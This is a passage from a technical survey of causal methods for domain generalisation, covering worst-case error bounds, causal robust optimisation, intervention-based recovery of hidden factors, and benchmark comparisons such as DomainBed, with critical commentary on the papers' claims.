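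Hidden causes could take any form, but canonical models, which Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in the 1990s, reduce them to a finite list of types. If a binary X affects a binary Y, each case belongs to one of four types, however complicated the hidden causes are: Y is always 0, Y is always 1, Y equals X, or Y is the opposite of X. A model only needs to specify how often each type occurs together with each value of X. When the diagram has no S node at Y, each type must be as common in the source as in the target.

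Another example in the paper has only X, Y and a hidden common cause. The target shares the mechanism of Y with source 1 and the mechanism of X with source 2. A classifier that predicts the opposite of X is wrong in about 10% of cases in source 1 and 5% in source 2. Finding its highest possible error rate in the target is a linear programme, and a short calculation shows how high it can go:

1. In source 1, 72% of cases have X = 1 and Y = 0, 18% have X = 0 and Y = 1, and in 10% the two are equal. The data would look like this if Y were always 0 in the 72%, always 1 in the 18%, and a copy of X in the 10%.
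2. In source 2, and therefore in the target, X = 1 in 14% of cases.
3. The hidden cause may pair types with values of X differently in the target. Suppose X = 1 occurs there only in cases where Y is always 1.
4. X then equals Y in all of the 72%, in 14 of the 18 percentage points, and in all of the 10%. The classifier is wrong in 96% of cases.

Low error in both sources therefore guarantees almost nothing here, even though each of the target's mechanisms also operates in one of the sources.

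The list of types grows quickly with the number of variables, so Jalaldoust and colleagues also use neural causal models. These have one neural network per mechanism and use random numbers in place of the hidden causes, with the same random number going to any two mechanisms that have a hidden common cause. The networks for two domains share parameters wherever the diagram assumes the same mechanism. Training fits the source networks to the source data and adjusts the target's free parameters to maximize the classifier's error. To save computation, the algorithm first learns any part of the system that the target shares entirely with one source, then keeps that part fixed.

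With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the neural search finds the true maximum error, but in practice it seems to stop short. It put the worst error at 90% for the classifier that uses W and 5% for the one that uses Z, although the equations allow values arbitrarily close to 100% and 10%. For the classifier that predicts the opposite of X, it found 18%, far below the 96% that the linear programme allows. Its results are therefore best read as lower bounds on the worst error, since other domains may be worse than those it found.

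### Training against the worst plausible domain

The same search can help train a classifier. Causal robust optimisation (CRO) repeats four steps:

1. Search for a plausible target domain where the current classifier does as badly as possible.
2. Generate data from that domain and add them to a collection.
3. Retrain the classifier to minimise its highest error rate over the collection.
4. Stop when a new search finds no domain that is noticeably worse than those already in the collection.

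Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that, with enough data and exact searches, the result has the lowest worst-case error of any classifier under the diagram. In the system with ten causes, CRO learned to predict Z and ignore everything else.

They also tested it on Colored MNIST, where the label is whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of images in one source and 80% in the other. The diagram allowed only the mechanism for colour to change. The search first produced a domain where green nearly always meant label 1, and the retrained classifier relied on colour. The next domain reversed the relation. The classifier trained on both ignored colour and used the digit's shape. Its worst-case error was about 25%, the same as a classifier trained on greyscale images. The standard version of the dataset flips a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone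 can't do much better.

The search found much higher worst-case errors for classifiers trained in other ways: 95% for ERM, 90% for a method that minimises the highest loss among the training domains, and 65% for invariant risk minimisation. The comparison is unequal, as the paper acknowledges, because only CRO receives the diagram. The diagram shows that only colour can change, which is most of what a learner would otherwise need to discover.

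In a simulation of Alzheimer's disease, the mechanism for blood pressure differed between the source and target hospitals. Predictors that used blood pressure did no better than chance in the worst case. A predictor that used only a symptom of the disease did better, because the mechanism for the symptom was the same in both.

A causal graph is unusually easy to draw for the digits because their designers chose the mechanism that sets the colour. Jalaldoust and colleagues note that images and text are hard to describe with a causal graph, and that guarantees are hard to state without one.

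### Transplanting features between domains

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) replace most of the diagram with assumptions about the features of a pretrained network. They treat prediction as two steps. Abduction infers a hidden cause from the input, and deduction predicts the label from the input and that cause. Different pairs of these steps can fit the source data but imply different predictions in the target.

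To search through these pairs, they assume that both steps have a simple form. Let w = φ(x) be the vector of d features that a fixed network computes from an input, and let the hidden cause take r values. In domain s,

- abduction: P(u | x) is the softmax of Aₛᵀw, which turns r scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
- deduction: P(Y = 1 | x, u) is the logistic function σ applied to each entry of Dᵀw, with one entry for each value of u.

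The matrix Aₛ depends on the domain, but D doesn't. A transplant from domain s to domain t moves a feature vector as follows:

T(w) = w + L(Aₛᵀ − Aₜᵀ)w, where AₛᵀL = I for every domain s and DᵀL = 0

Here I is the identity matrix. Multiplying T(w) by Aₜᵀ gives Aₛᵀw, and multiplying T(w) by Dᵀ gives Dᵀw. Reading T(w) in domain t therefore leads to the same inference about the hidden cause as reading w in domain s, and to the same answer for each value of that cause, so the predictions must be equal.

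In the paper's example, panels of people answer moral questions. A question about testing a risky drug on a volunteer might attract mostly people who care about outcomes on one panel and mostly people who care about rules on another. A transplant turns the drug question's feature vector into that of another question, one that attracts the same mix of people on the second panel as the drug question did on the first. People with the same values would also answer both questions the same way.

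The target's matrix is unknown, so the adversary in the CRO loop chooses one that is consistent with the source labels. The adversary uses it to transplant source data into an imagined target where the current classifier does badly. The learner then retrains on all the imagined targets so far.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that this loop ends with the lowest possible worst-case loss over the plausible targets. The theorem assumes unlimited source data, perfect optimisation, a binary label, finitely many inputs, a fixed deduction step and the simple forms above. It also assumes closure, meaning that if a feature vector occurs in one domain, its transplant occurs in the others. A training penalty can measure and reduce violations of closure between pairs of source domains, but not for the target, because there are no target inputs to compare with.

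A second theorem applies when closure holds only approximately. If each transplanted vector lies within a distance ε of one that occurs, the best worst-case loss rises by at most (Lₕ/δ) · ε. Lₕ is the most the predicted probability can change per unit of distance, and δ is the smallest probability the classifier may assign to a label. With Lₕ = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the increase is at most 0.2. But ε also includes the distance in the target, which nobody can measure without target data.

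If closure holds and certain feature distributions also match after the transplant, the part of the feature vector that transplants leave unchanged has the same relation to the label in every domain. This predictor invariance is a result of the work rather than its goal. The distributions that must match are those of transplanted features, whereas methods such as DANN and CORAL match features without transplanting them.

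The table gives accuracies in per cent. OfficeHome is a set of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. The figures for PACS and OfficeHome are averages over the four possible test styles.

| Method | Reversed Colored MNIST | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 85.5 | 66.5 |
| DANN | 10.0 | 83.6 | 65.9 |
| CDANN | 10.2 | 82.6 | 65.8 |
| MMD | 9.9 | 84.6 | 66.3 |
| CORAL | 9.9 | 86.2 | 68.7 |
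| CRO with transplants | 76.0 | 84.6 | 69.3 |

On the digits with the colour relation reversed, all 14 existing methods in the comparison scored between 9.8% and 10.5%. A classifier that follows colour would score about 10%, because colour disagrees with the label in 90% of the target images. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim took these baseline scores from an earlier benchmark study that used the same network, tuning budget and rule for choosing models. The rule uses only data from the training domains, where following colour appears to work well.

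The method also requires choosing r, the number of values of the hidden cause, without knowing the true number. On the reversed digits, the error rate stayed near 23% for values of r up to 113, then rose to about 90% at r = 128. That equals the number of features, so the condition DᵀL = 0 leaves none for the deduction step. According to the paper, a transplant needs at least (K + 2)r features for K source domains, so r can be at most 32 here. The good results for larger r therefore don't depend on the construction as the theory describes it.

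On PACS, the method was slightly worse than ERM. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that drawing style affects which object people recognise, and that the deduction step therefore also changes between domains. On OfficeHome, the method had the highest average, but its 0.6-point lead over CORAL is within the variation between runs. It showed a large gain only on the digits, whose construction matches the assumptions.

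Another experiment checked whether the assumptions can all hold at once with real text features. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, answered 680 moral dilemmas while taking on different sets of values, and the researchers built three panels of 14,000 answers each. Predicting in two steps was as accurate as ordinary logistic regression on one panel (81%) and about 5 points less accurate on the other two. The researchers designed the panels to satisfy the assumptions, so the experiment tests the estimation, not whether real domains satisfy those assumptions.

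### Intervals for the effect of an intervention

The bounds so far concern error rates. For the label response, Felekis and colleagues derive intervals from the best approximate map between two domains when no exact one exists. Their method can also be used without any target data, but the user must supply:

- a causal graph for both domains, with linear equations and additive noise.
- a fully specified model of the source.
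- a list of the mechanisms that may differ in the target.
- a limit on how far the coefficients and the noise in those mechanisms may move.
- if known, the direction in which a coefficient is likely to move.

The limit on size is the main difference from partial transportability, which lets a mechanism change in any way if the diagram allows it to change at all.

Consider the smallest graph in which an effect cannot be transported: X affects Y, a hidden cause affects both, and the mechanism of Y may differ in the target. Let X be the hectares of undergrowth that rangers plant in a park, and let Y be the number of deer sightings per week above the usual level. Suppose experiments in the source park show that each hectare adds two sightings. In the target the user allows this coefficient to differ by up to 0.5, and the average of the noise in Y to shift by up to 0.3. The mean of Y under do(X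 = x) then lies within

2x ± (0.5·|x| + 0.3)

The range is 1.2 to 2.8 sightings for one hectare and 5.7 to 10.3 for four. If x = 0, only the 0.3 remains, because any change in the coefficient is multiplied by zero.

In larger graphs the half-width has three parts: the error of the map itself, the largest change that the allowed coefficients can cause in the quantity of interest, and the largest change that the noise can cause. Felekis and colleagues call this the directional certificate, and it applies to averages and other linear quantities. A general certificate covers any quantity that changes smoothly with the distribution, such as a mean, but it is wider because it must allow for changes in every direction. In the example, with a noise standard deviation of 1, the general certificate's half-width is 1.8 for one hectare and 1.5 for no planting, compared with 0.8 and 0.3 for the directional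 certificate.

They tested both kinds of interval on three families of simulated data and one ecological dataset. The intervals contained the true effect whenever the limits on the shift were wide enough to include the actual shift. The directional certificate was several times narrower where both intervals were informative, and in some cases it was the only informative one.

"Informative" is a weak standard here. Felekis and colleagues call an interval vacuous only if it is at least ten times as wide as the typical size of the effects under study. If effects are typically around 2, an interval from −8 to 10 counts as informative, even though it doesn't show whether planting attracts deer or drives them away.

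The result also depends on limits that someone has to choose. Observational data from the target can help with that choice, but not always. If undergrowth follows the season exactly, the data determine only the sum of the two effects on deer. The effect of undergrowth could fall from 2 to 0 while the effect of the season rises by 2, and the data would look the same. A user who inferred a small shift from the matching data would get a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

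### What a few labelled target examples add

Researchers can check predictions directly against labelled examples from the target. In the system with ten causes, 100 labelled target cases would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 49% from one of 4%, even without a diagram. It is harder to say how much a few examples can help in building a new predictor.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, study this problem in systems whose mechanisms recur in different places. In their first example, the inputs are three digits. The label is X₁ − X₂ plus some noise, modulo 10, in the source, and X₃ − X₂ plus the same noise, modulo 10, in the target. If the digits are independent and uniformly distributed, no set of inputs that helps predict the label in the source has the same relation to it in the target, so a method that looks for invariant features would find nothing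 useful. But because both domains use the same operation, someone who knows which inputs it takes in each can learn noisy subtraction from the source and apply it to X₃ and X₂ without any target data.

Mechanisms can also combine to produce a label that no source contains. Suppose the source has examples of the maximum, minimum and difference of two numbers, and the target label is the two numbers' greatest common divisor. Repeatedly replacing the pair with the smaller number and the difference leads to the answer. For example, 18 and 12 become 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the greatest common divisor is 6. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call such a sequence of learned steps a circuit.

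Learning is faster when more steps have a match in the source. If the causal graphs and the matches are known, the error from a matched step shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of source examples, while the error from an unmatched step shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the much smaller number of target examples.

When the graphs and matches are unknown, the target examples have to select the circuit. The algorithm builds candidate circuits from mechanisms learned in the source and keeps the one that predicts held-out target data best. For a circuit with k steps, this selection adds an error of at most the order of

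√(k³ log k / n)

Adaptation is therefore fast if a circuit of up to about the cube root of n steps is enough, where n is the number of labelled target examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 examples would allow about 10 steps and 8,000 about 20. If the source contains no matching mechanisms, the learner does little better than it would with the target examples alone.

Trying every circuit takes too long for large systems, so Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also train a neural version by gradient descent. It adapted quickly when suitable mechanisms existed, with or without labels for the intermediate steps, and slowly when none did. On the greatest common divisor task, its accuracy came close to that of a predictor given the correct circuit.

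The main theory assumes discrete variables and no hidden common causes, so it doesn't cover the parks where the season affects both undergrowth and deer. More labelled photographs wouldn't reveal the effect of planting in those parks.

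## Can data from interventions close the gap?

Rangers can measure the label response directly by planting undergrowth in both parks and counting the deer. To intervene on a learned feature, researchers first need to know which factor in the world it represents. Research in causal representation learning therefore examines which data are enough to recover the hidden factors behind a set of images.

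### Why passive data cannot fix the coordinates

Rewriting a network in new coordinates leaves its predictions unchanged, as the shape and texture example showed. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the new coordinates can also have the same joint distribution as the old ones, even when every new coordinate depends on every old one. If two or more independent factors generate the images, infinitely many one-to-one mappings produce such coordinates.

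For example, let size s and brightness b be independent standard normal factors. Then (s + b)/√2 and (s − b)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. A model that generates the pictures from these mixtures produces the same pictures with the same probabilities, so even unlimited pictures can't show which pair of factors is real.

A method could still succeed if its built-in preferences suit the data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, and found no method that succeeded reliably. Random seeds and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

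### What an intervention on a hidden factor adds

An intervention changes how one factor arises but not how the factors produce the recorded data. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, study the case where both processes are linear. In their example, Z₂ affects Z₁, and we record only X₁ and X₂:

Z₂ = ε₂, Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

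The noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. Two unrelated factors W₁ and W₂, also with variance 1, explain the data equally well:

X₁ = −2W₁ + 4W₂, X₂ = 2W₁ − 3W₂

Reducing the variance of Z₂ to ¼ doesn't distinguish the model from its rival, because reducing the variance of W₂ in the rival model has the same effect on the data. An intervention on Z₁ can distinguish them. If Z₁ becomes independent noise with variance 1, the variance of X₁ falls from 20 to 8, but no change to W₁ alone can bring it below 16 in the rival model.

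Squires and colleagues prove that one such intervention on each factor, together with passive data, is enough. Each intervention must be perfect, meaning it cuts the factor off from its causes, although the factor may still vary at random. Researchers don't need to know which factor each intervention changed. In the worst case, leaving even one factor without an intervention makes recovery impossible. Softer interventions, which change a factor's dependence on its causes without removing it, reveal only which factors lie upstream of which. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the result for perfect interventions to cases with more factors than recorded variables, where the noise must be non-Gaussian.

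Pixels are rarely linear functions of anything meaningful. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, allow any polynomial mixing that loses no information. Their main result uses interventions that hold one factor at a constant value, and the argument has two steps:

1. Train an encoder together with a polynomial decoder that reconstructs the images. Every learned feature must then be a weighted sum of the true factors plus a constant.
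2. Require one feature to be constant on the interventional images. In these images one factor is constant and the others vary freely. A feature that gave weight to any other factor would vary too, so it can depend only on the constant factor.

Ahuja and colleagues note that the second step can also be done without an experiment, by selecting ordinary images with a fixed background colour, provided the other factors still vary freely. From these images, we can learn which feature represents the background without learning how the label responds to that feature, because the labels follow P(Y | Z = z), not P(Y | do(Z = z)).

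*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth, invertible mixing and any mechanisms. The mixing is the same in every dataset, so it cancels when we divide an image's probability density under an intervention by its density without one. If the intervention acts on a factor with no causes, this ratio depends on that factor alone, which prevents the corresponding learned feature from depending on the others. The argument holds only if the intervention changes the ratio everywhere. With two factors and unknown intervention targets, the original and changed mechanisms must also not be finely tuned to each other.

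These are the requirements for full recovery of the factors:

| Result | Relations between factors | Mixing | Interventions needed | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention per factor, plus passive data | Order and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any | Polynomial | One per factor that fixes its value, plus passive data | Order, shift and scale |
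| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two factors | Any without hidden common causes | Any smooth, invertible | One perfect intervention per factor, plus passive data | Order and nonlinear rescaling |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, more factors | Any without hidden common causes | Any smooth, invertible | Two different perfect interventions per factor, in known pairs | Order and nonlinear rescaling |

Under imperfect interventions, Ahuja and colleagues can separate only groups of factors, and the features within a group may remain mixed. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) considers factors that are linearly related but nonlinearly mixed, and recovers them except for their order and scale. In *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (2023), Jiang and Aragam recover the causal graph between hidden variables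 under certain conditions, with at most one unknown intervention per variable.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that no further interventional data can determine the order of the factors or how each one is rescaled. A recovered representation therefore can't be used to predict exactly what happens when a factor is set to a given physical value. But the strength of each causal influence, measured by how much the joint distribution changes when the influence is removed, is the same in every solution.

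### Domains as unknown interventions

Domain generalisation data rarely come from labelled experiments, but one can treat the differences between domains as unrecorded interventions. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) do this in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* without knowing which mechanisms changed. Several mechanisms may change at once, and the factors may still depend on their causes. In the basic version, each factor is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and these functions can't all be linear.

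In return, the theorem needs many domains whose mechanisms vary in sufficiently different ways. Their number must be at least

3n + 3e + t − 2s + 1

Here n is the number of factors, and s is the number of factors that don't affect any others. In a graph that links any two factors that remain dependent once all the others are known, e is the number of links and t is the number of triangles. Three factors in a chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ require 14 domains, whereas PACS has four.

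With enough domains, the method recovers the whole causal graph. But a recovered factor may still be mixed with any direct cause that also directly affects all of that factor's effects. In the chain, Z₃ has no effects, so the recovered Z₃ may also depend on Z₂. Ng and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with three factors but did not test the method on real data.

Treating domains as interventions is justified only if the same process turns factors into images in every domain. If hospitals use different scanners, the scanner settings must count as factors too. Von Kügelgen et al. and Ng et al. also assume that every combination of factor values can occur in every domain. Hospitals that use the same range of stains in different proportions might meet this condition, but PACS doesn't, because its photo domain contains no sketches. The factors also must not have hidden common causes,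 so in the parks the season would have to be one of the recovered factors.

The results that require perfect interventions are even harder to apply. If a hospital stains every sample darker but still sends patients with large tumours to a different laboratory, the stain still depends on the patient's condition. Assigning stains at random would remove that dependence.

The domains must also differ. Parks A and B have the same distribution of undergrowth and deer, so we learn nothing new about those variables from a second park. A matching method that makes the features' distributions equal across domains likewise removes the feature differences that these theorems rely on.

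Current methods also struggle when researchers know and control the factors. For *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built an optical experiment whose control inputs were the true factors. None of the methods they selected recovered these factors consistently. Most failed even when they replaced the experiment with a simpler simulation, so the complexity of real data can't be the only cause.

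### Training on known interventions

When researchers know which variable an intervention changed and have labels for that variable and its causes, they can use the intervention to improve a predictor without recovering every hidden factor. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) relies on the fact that setting a variable makes it independent of its former causes. For example, pneumonia can cause fluid around the lungs. A network might use the fluid as a shortcut to diagnose pneumonia, and then fail on patients whose fluid has another cause.

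Let A be the cause and B the effect. Their method, RepLIn, learns a separate feature vector for each, F_A and F_B, and minimises

prediction loss + λ₁ · dependence(F_A, F_B) + λ₂ · self-dependence loss

The dependence term is a normalised kernel measure that equals zero when the two feature vectors are independent. It uses only examples in which someone has set B, because A and B are related in the other examples. The last term favours feature vectors that retain information about their own variables, since vectors that contain no information would also be independent.

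Independence alone doesn't determine which feature vector represents which variable. In a linear version of the problem, F_A and F_B are independent both when each represents its own variable and when the two are swapped. Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that if a large enough share of the training examples is interventional, the correct arrangement predicts the training labels with lower error than the swapped one, so the labels rule out the swap.

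Their main test, Windmill, uses artificial points arranged like the blades of a windmill. A determines the blade and B the distance from the centre. In passive data B always equals A, while under intervention a fair coin flip sets B. In a first experiment with 39,600 passive and 400 interventional examples, ERM predicted A correctly for nearly 100% of passive test points but only 59% of interventional ones. The network had learned to rely on distance, which is easier to detect than the twisted blades.

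The table shows the percentage accuracy in predicting A on interventional data for different shares of interventional training examples. "Resampled" means interventional and passive examples have equal weight. The best alternative is the highest score among ERM, resampled ERM and six domain generalisation methods.

| Method | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.9 | 69.9 | 62.8 | 59.5 | 60.2 |
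| Resampled ERM | 73.7 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Best alternative | 80.1 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 73.9 |
| RepLIn | 87.9 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 73.6 | 67.5 |
| Resampled RepLIn | 88.5 | 88.1 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 78.4 |

Only the resampled version of RepLIn beats every alternative at every share, although Sreekumar and Boddeti write that RepLIn does so without qualification. The plain version falls behind several alternatives at 5% and 1%. The resampled results are good evidence that the independence term helps, since resampled ERM uses the same data with the same weights and scores 8 to 17 points lower.

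In a larger system, where two fair coins, A and B, determined three other variables, the benefit depended more on the amount of interventional data. When half of the training data came from interventions, RepLIn raised accuracy for A from 80% to 95% in tests that intervened on one of those three variables. At 30%, the gain was under 3 percentage points, and at 10%, RepLIn did slightly worse than resampled ERM.

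Sreekumar and Boddeti also tested RepLIn on CelebA, a set of face photographs, with 30,000 training images. They selected images so that smiling and gender were related in the passive data and independent in the "interventional" data. RepLIn's relative loss of accuracy between the two was 4 to 7% lower than that of resampled ERM. It also lost less accuracy on CivilComments, a set of online comments, where toxicity and mentions of women always occurred together in the passive data. These tests show that RepLIn loses less accuracy when a correlation disappears. They don't measure how any label responds to an intervention, because nobody changed a face or a comment.

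### Imitating an intervention with passive data

Interventional data are expensive, so a method that could imitate them would be valuable. Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, propose one that trains on passive data from a single domain. Feature Matching Intervention (FMI) assumes that ordinary training learns a spurious feature, such as the colour of a digit, and uses the resulting predictions to remove that feature's relation to the label:

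1. Train a first network in the ordinary way.
2. Divide the training examples by the label this network predicts.
3. Within each group, select equal numbers of examples with each true label.
4. Train a second network on the selected examples.

Suppose the first network uses colour to sort 1,000 images into two classes of 500 and is right for 450 images in each class. FMI can then keep at most 50 correctly classified and 50 incorrectly classified images from each class, or 200 in total. Colour no longer predicts the label among these images, so the second network has to use something else.

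Li and Xie describe this selection as equivalent to an intervention on the spurious feature. But the selection uses only the observed labels and predictions, so it can't distinguish systems that produce the same data but respond differently to an intervention.

Parks A and B are such a pair. In both parks, the selection makes undergrowth and deer independent. Planting would do the same in park B, but in park A the selection discards a real cause. The method is still subject to the limits that the causal hierarchy theorem places on passive data, because it replaces the missing experiment with an assumption that the feature learned first has no effect on the label.

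The theorem behind FMI rests on several further assumptions:

- There are no hidden variables in the causal graph.
- The label follows a linear rule on the true feature, apart from random flips at the same rate in every domain.
- The image determines both features, and their ranges don't change between domains.
- The possible domains include all interventions on the two features.

According to the theorem, FMI's second network then has the lowest possible worst-case error. However, the theorem's assumptions conflict in one of the two causal structures it covers, where the label does not affect the spurious feature. In that structure, the classifier with the lowest training error must follow the true rule. The first network can use the spurious feature only if that feature gives the same predictions as the rule, in which case the network's mistakes are all random flips. Balancing the correct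 and incorrect predictions then removes every relation between image and label, so the second network has nothing to learn.

FMI can still work in this structure if ordinary training stops before reaching the best classifier. Li and Xie tested it on artificial data in which the animal features were a hundred times smaller than the background features. FMI made no test errors, while ERM and three other methods had error rates of 38 to 50%.

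On Colored MNIST, the result depended on what the first network learned. When the test domain reversed a colour relation that both training domains shared, FMI reached 57.9% accuracy and ERM 10.0%. When the two training domains had opposite colour relations, FMI fell to 27.0% in one test, compared with 49.9% for ERM. Li and Xie suggest that FMI lost too many examples in the selection and needed longer training. But too little data would normally push accuracy towards 50%, the rate for guessing, and 27.0% is far below that. More likely, the first network had learned the digit's shape, so the selection removed shape and left colour.

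On photographs of landbirds against water, FMI scored 64.8% and ERM scored 54.8%. Chevalley and colleagues' matching method scored 68.6% with the CORAL distance, although Li and Xie write that FMI consistently outperformed the other methods.

Li and Xie offer a check on whether the first feature is spurious, but it needs data from a second domain. It tests whether the first network's predictions relate to the true label in the same way in both domains. In their example, 200 images from the second domain were enough to reveal a difference. A difference shows that the feature is unreliable for prediction, but not that the feature has no effect on the label.

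### Choosing an invariance from the data

A different approach is to keep the usual training domains and learn which observational invariance suits them. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, start from the three causal structures of Wang and Veitch, each of which calls for a different invariance. Their method, SaCRL, measures how far the current features violate each one. With violations V₁, V₂ and V₃, the weight of invariance k is

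αₖ = exp(−βVₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βVⱼ)

The training penalty concentrates on the least violated invariance, and more so as β grows. The reasoning is that features can satisfy the right invariance and still predict well, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one.

This requires domains that differ in the right ways. For a feature that records only the undergrowth in parks A and B, all three violations are zero and each weight is one third, which is reasonable because the data give no basis for choosing among the three.

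When the domains differ and one of the three structures is correct, SaCRL usually selects the correct one. It did so in at least 95% of runs on artificial data with 5,000 examples, and in 75 to 95% of runs on five datasets simulated from published causal networks.

The results on images are less clear. On Colored MNIST, SaCRL averaged 45.2% on the test domain, above ERM's 27.2% but below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels. With a fixed pretrained encoder, it averaged 64.3% on PACS and 59.6% on OfficeHome, compared with 62.2% and 56.5% for ERM. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the test domain, which nobody can do for a new domain, so these gains may be overstated. When they trained the whole network and tested it on the photographs in PACS, SaCRL reached 95.0% and ERM 95.1%.

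On PACS, statistical tests rejected all three invariances, whichever style Behnam and Wang left out of training. Predictor invariance came closest to holding when they left out photographs or cartoons, and class-conditional matching came closest when they left out art or sketches. The closest invariance therefore depends on the training domains and doesn't establish one causal structure for all of PACS.

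## Do invariant or causal features predict better in new domains?

A paper that introduces a training method usually reports that the method beats ERM on new domains. When other researchers compare many methods under equal conditions, most of that advantage disappears. Models that use only the causes of a label also tend to do worse than models that use every available feature. Researchers mainly disagree about whether the datasets in these comparisons contain the changes that invariant features should withstand.

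### DomainBed

Every matching method has settings to choose, such as the penalty weight λ, but in domain generalisation there are no data from the new domain to choose them with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, noted that some papers did not explain how they chose theirs, so they may have used the test data. To compare methods fairly, they built DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets, nine methods and three rules for choosing settings:

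- Training-domain validation: hold back a fifth of the data from each training domain, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on these data.
- Leave one domain out: train without each training domain in turn, and choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains.
- Test-domain validation: choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the test domain. This rule serves only as a reference, since nobody could use it for a truly new domain.

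Each domain took a turn as the test domain while the networks trained on the rest. Every method got 20 random combinations of settings, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. These are the average test accuracies in per cent for ERM and the five methods that enforce an invariance:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Test-domain validation |
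|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| CDANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, for example with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They suspect it did better because they used a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning, and they note that the same improvements might help competing methods too.

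Colored MNIST was the exception. With settings chosen using the test domain, IRM averaged 70.2% on this dataset and ERM 58.5%. With training-domain validation, both scored about 52%, because networks that rely on colour do well in the training domains and are therefore selected. IRM can evidently produce a predictor that relies less on colour, but someone without test-domain data would not have picked it. On the other six datasets, IRM was about 1.8 points behind ERM even with test-domain validation.

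Since then, networks pretrained on huge collections of web images have raised DomainBed scores substantially. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that these gains may come from the pretraining rather than from better use of the training domains. They found that recent methods do well on images the pretrained network already associates with the right class name, and they call for work on the images it doesn't.

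The web images may even include the supposedly new domain, such as sketches. Mayilvahanan et al. (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) trained CLIP, a model that learns from captioned web images, on separate collections of natural images and renditions such as drawings. They found that a significant part of CLIP's performance came from training examples in the same style as the test images.

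Results for causal methods changed little between 2020 and 2026. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) write that ERM frequently outperforms these methods on realistic benchmarks. They attribute this to the training domains often not revealing which features are invariant, and to the invariant features possibly being only weak predictors in the domain of interest.

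### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

Colored MNIST differs from the other DomainBed datasets because the relation between colour and label changes between domains. In the others, the images may look different, as a cartoon of a dog does from a photograph of one, but their style probably doesn't indicate a different label. *OoD-Bench* (2022) calls the change in Colored MNIST correlation shift and the change in the others diversity shift. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly criticizes DomainBed because its datasets, apart from Colored MNIST, do not focus on spurious correlations.

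Even a correlation shift may be too weak to expose a model that depends on an unreliable feature. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* uses the example of a model that calls any animal on green grass a cow, because cows usually appear on pasture in the training images and camels on sand. Suppose an animal's shape gives the right answer for 75% of photographs in every domain, and the background does so for 90% of photographs in training. Some models follow the background more often than others and use the shape for the remaining photographs, which we can treat as a random selection. Their accuracies are:

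| Share of photographs where the model follows the background | Training domain | Test domain, background right for 80% | Test domain, background right for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 90% | 80% | 10% |

In the test domain where the background predicts the correct label for 80% of photographs, it is less reliable than in training but still more reliable than shape. The models that rely on it most therefore score highest in both domains, and a method that removes the background appears to reduce accuracy. The models' ranking in the test domain reverses only when the background predicts the correct label for fewer than 75% of photographs.

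Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, turn this reasoning into a test of the benchmark:

1. Train many models and measure each one's accuracy in the training domains and in the test domain.
2. Plot the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model.
3. If the points rise together, a pattern known as accuracy on the line, the benchmark is unsuitable for judging whether a method avoids harmful spurious correlations.

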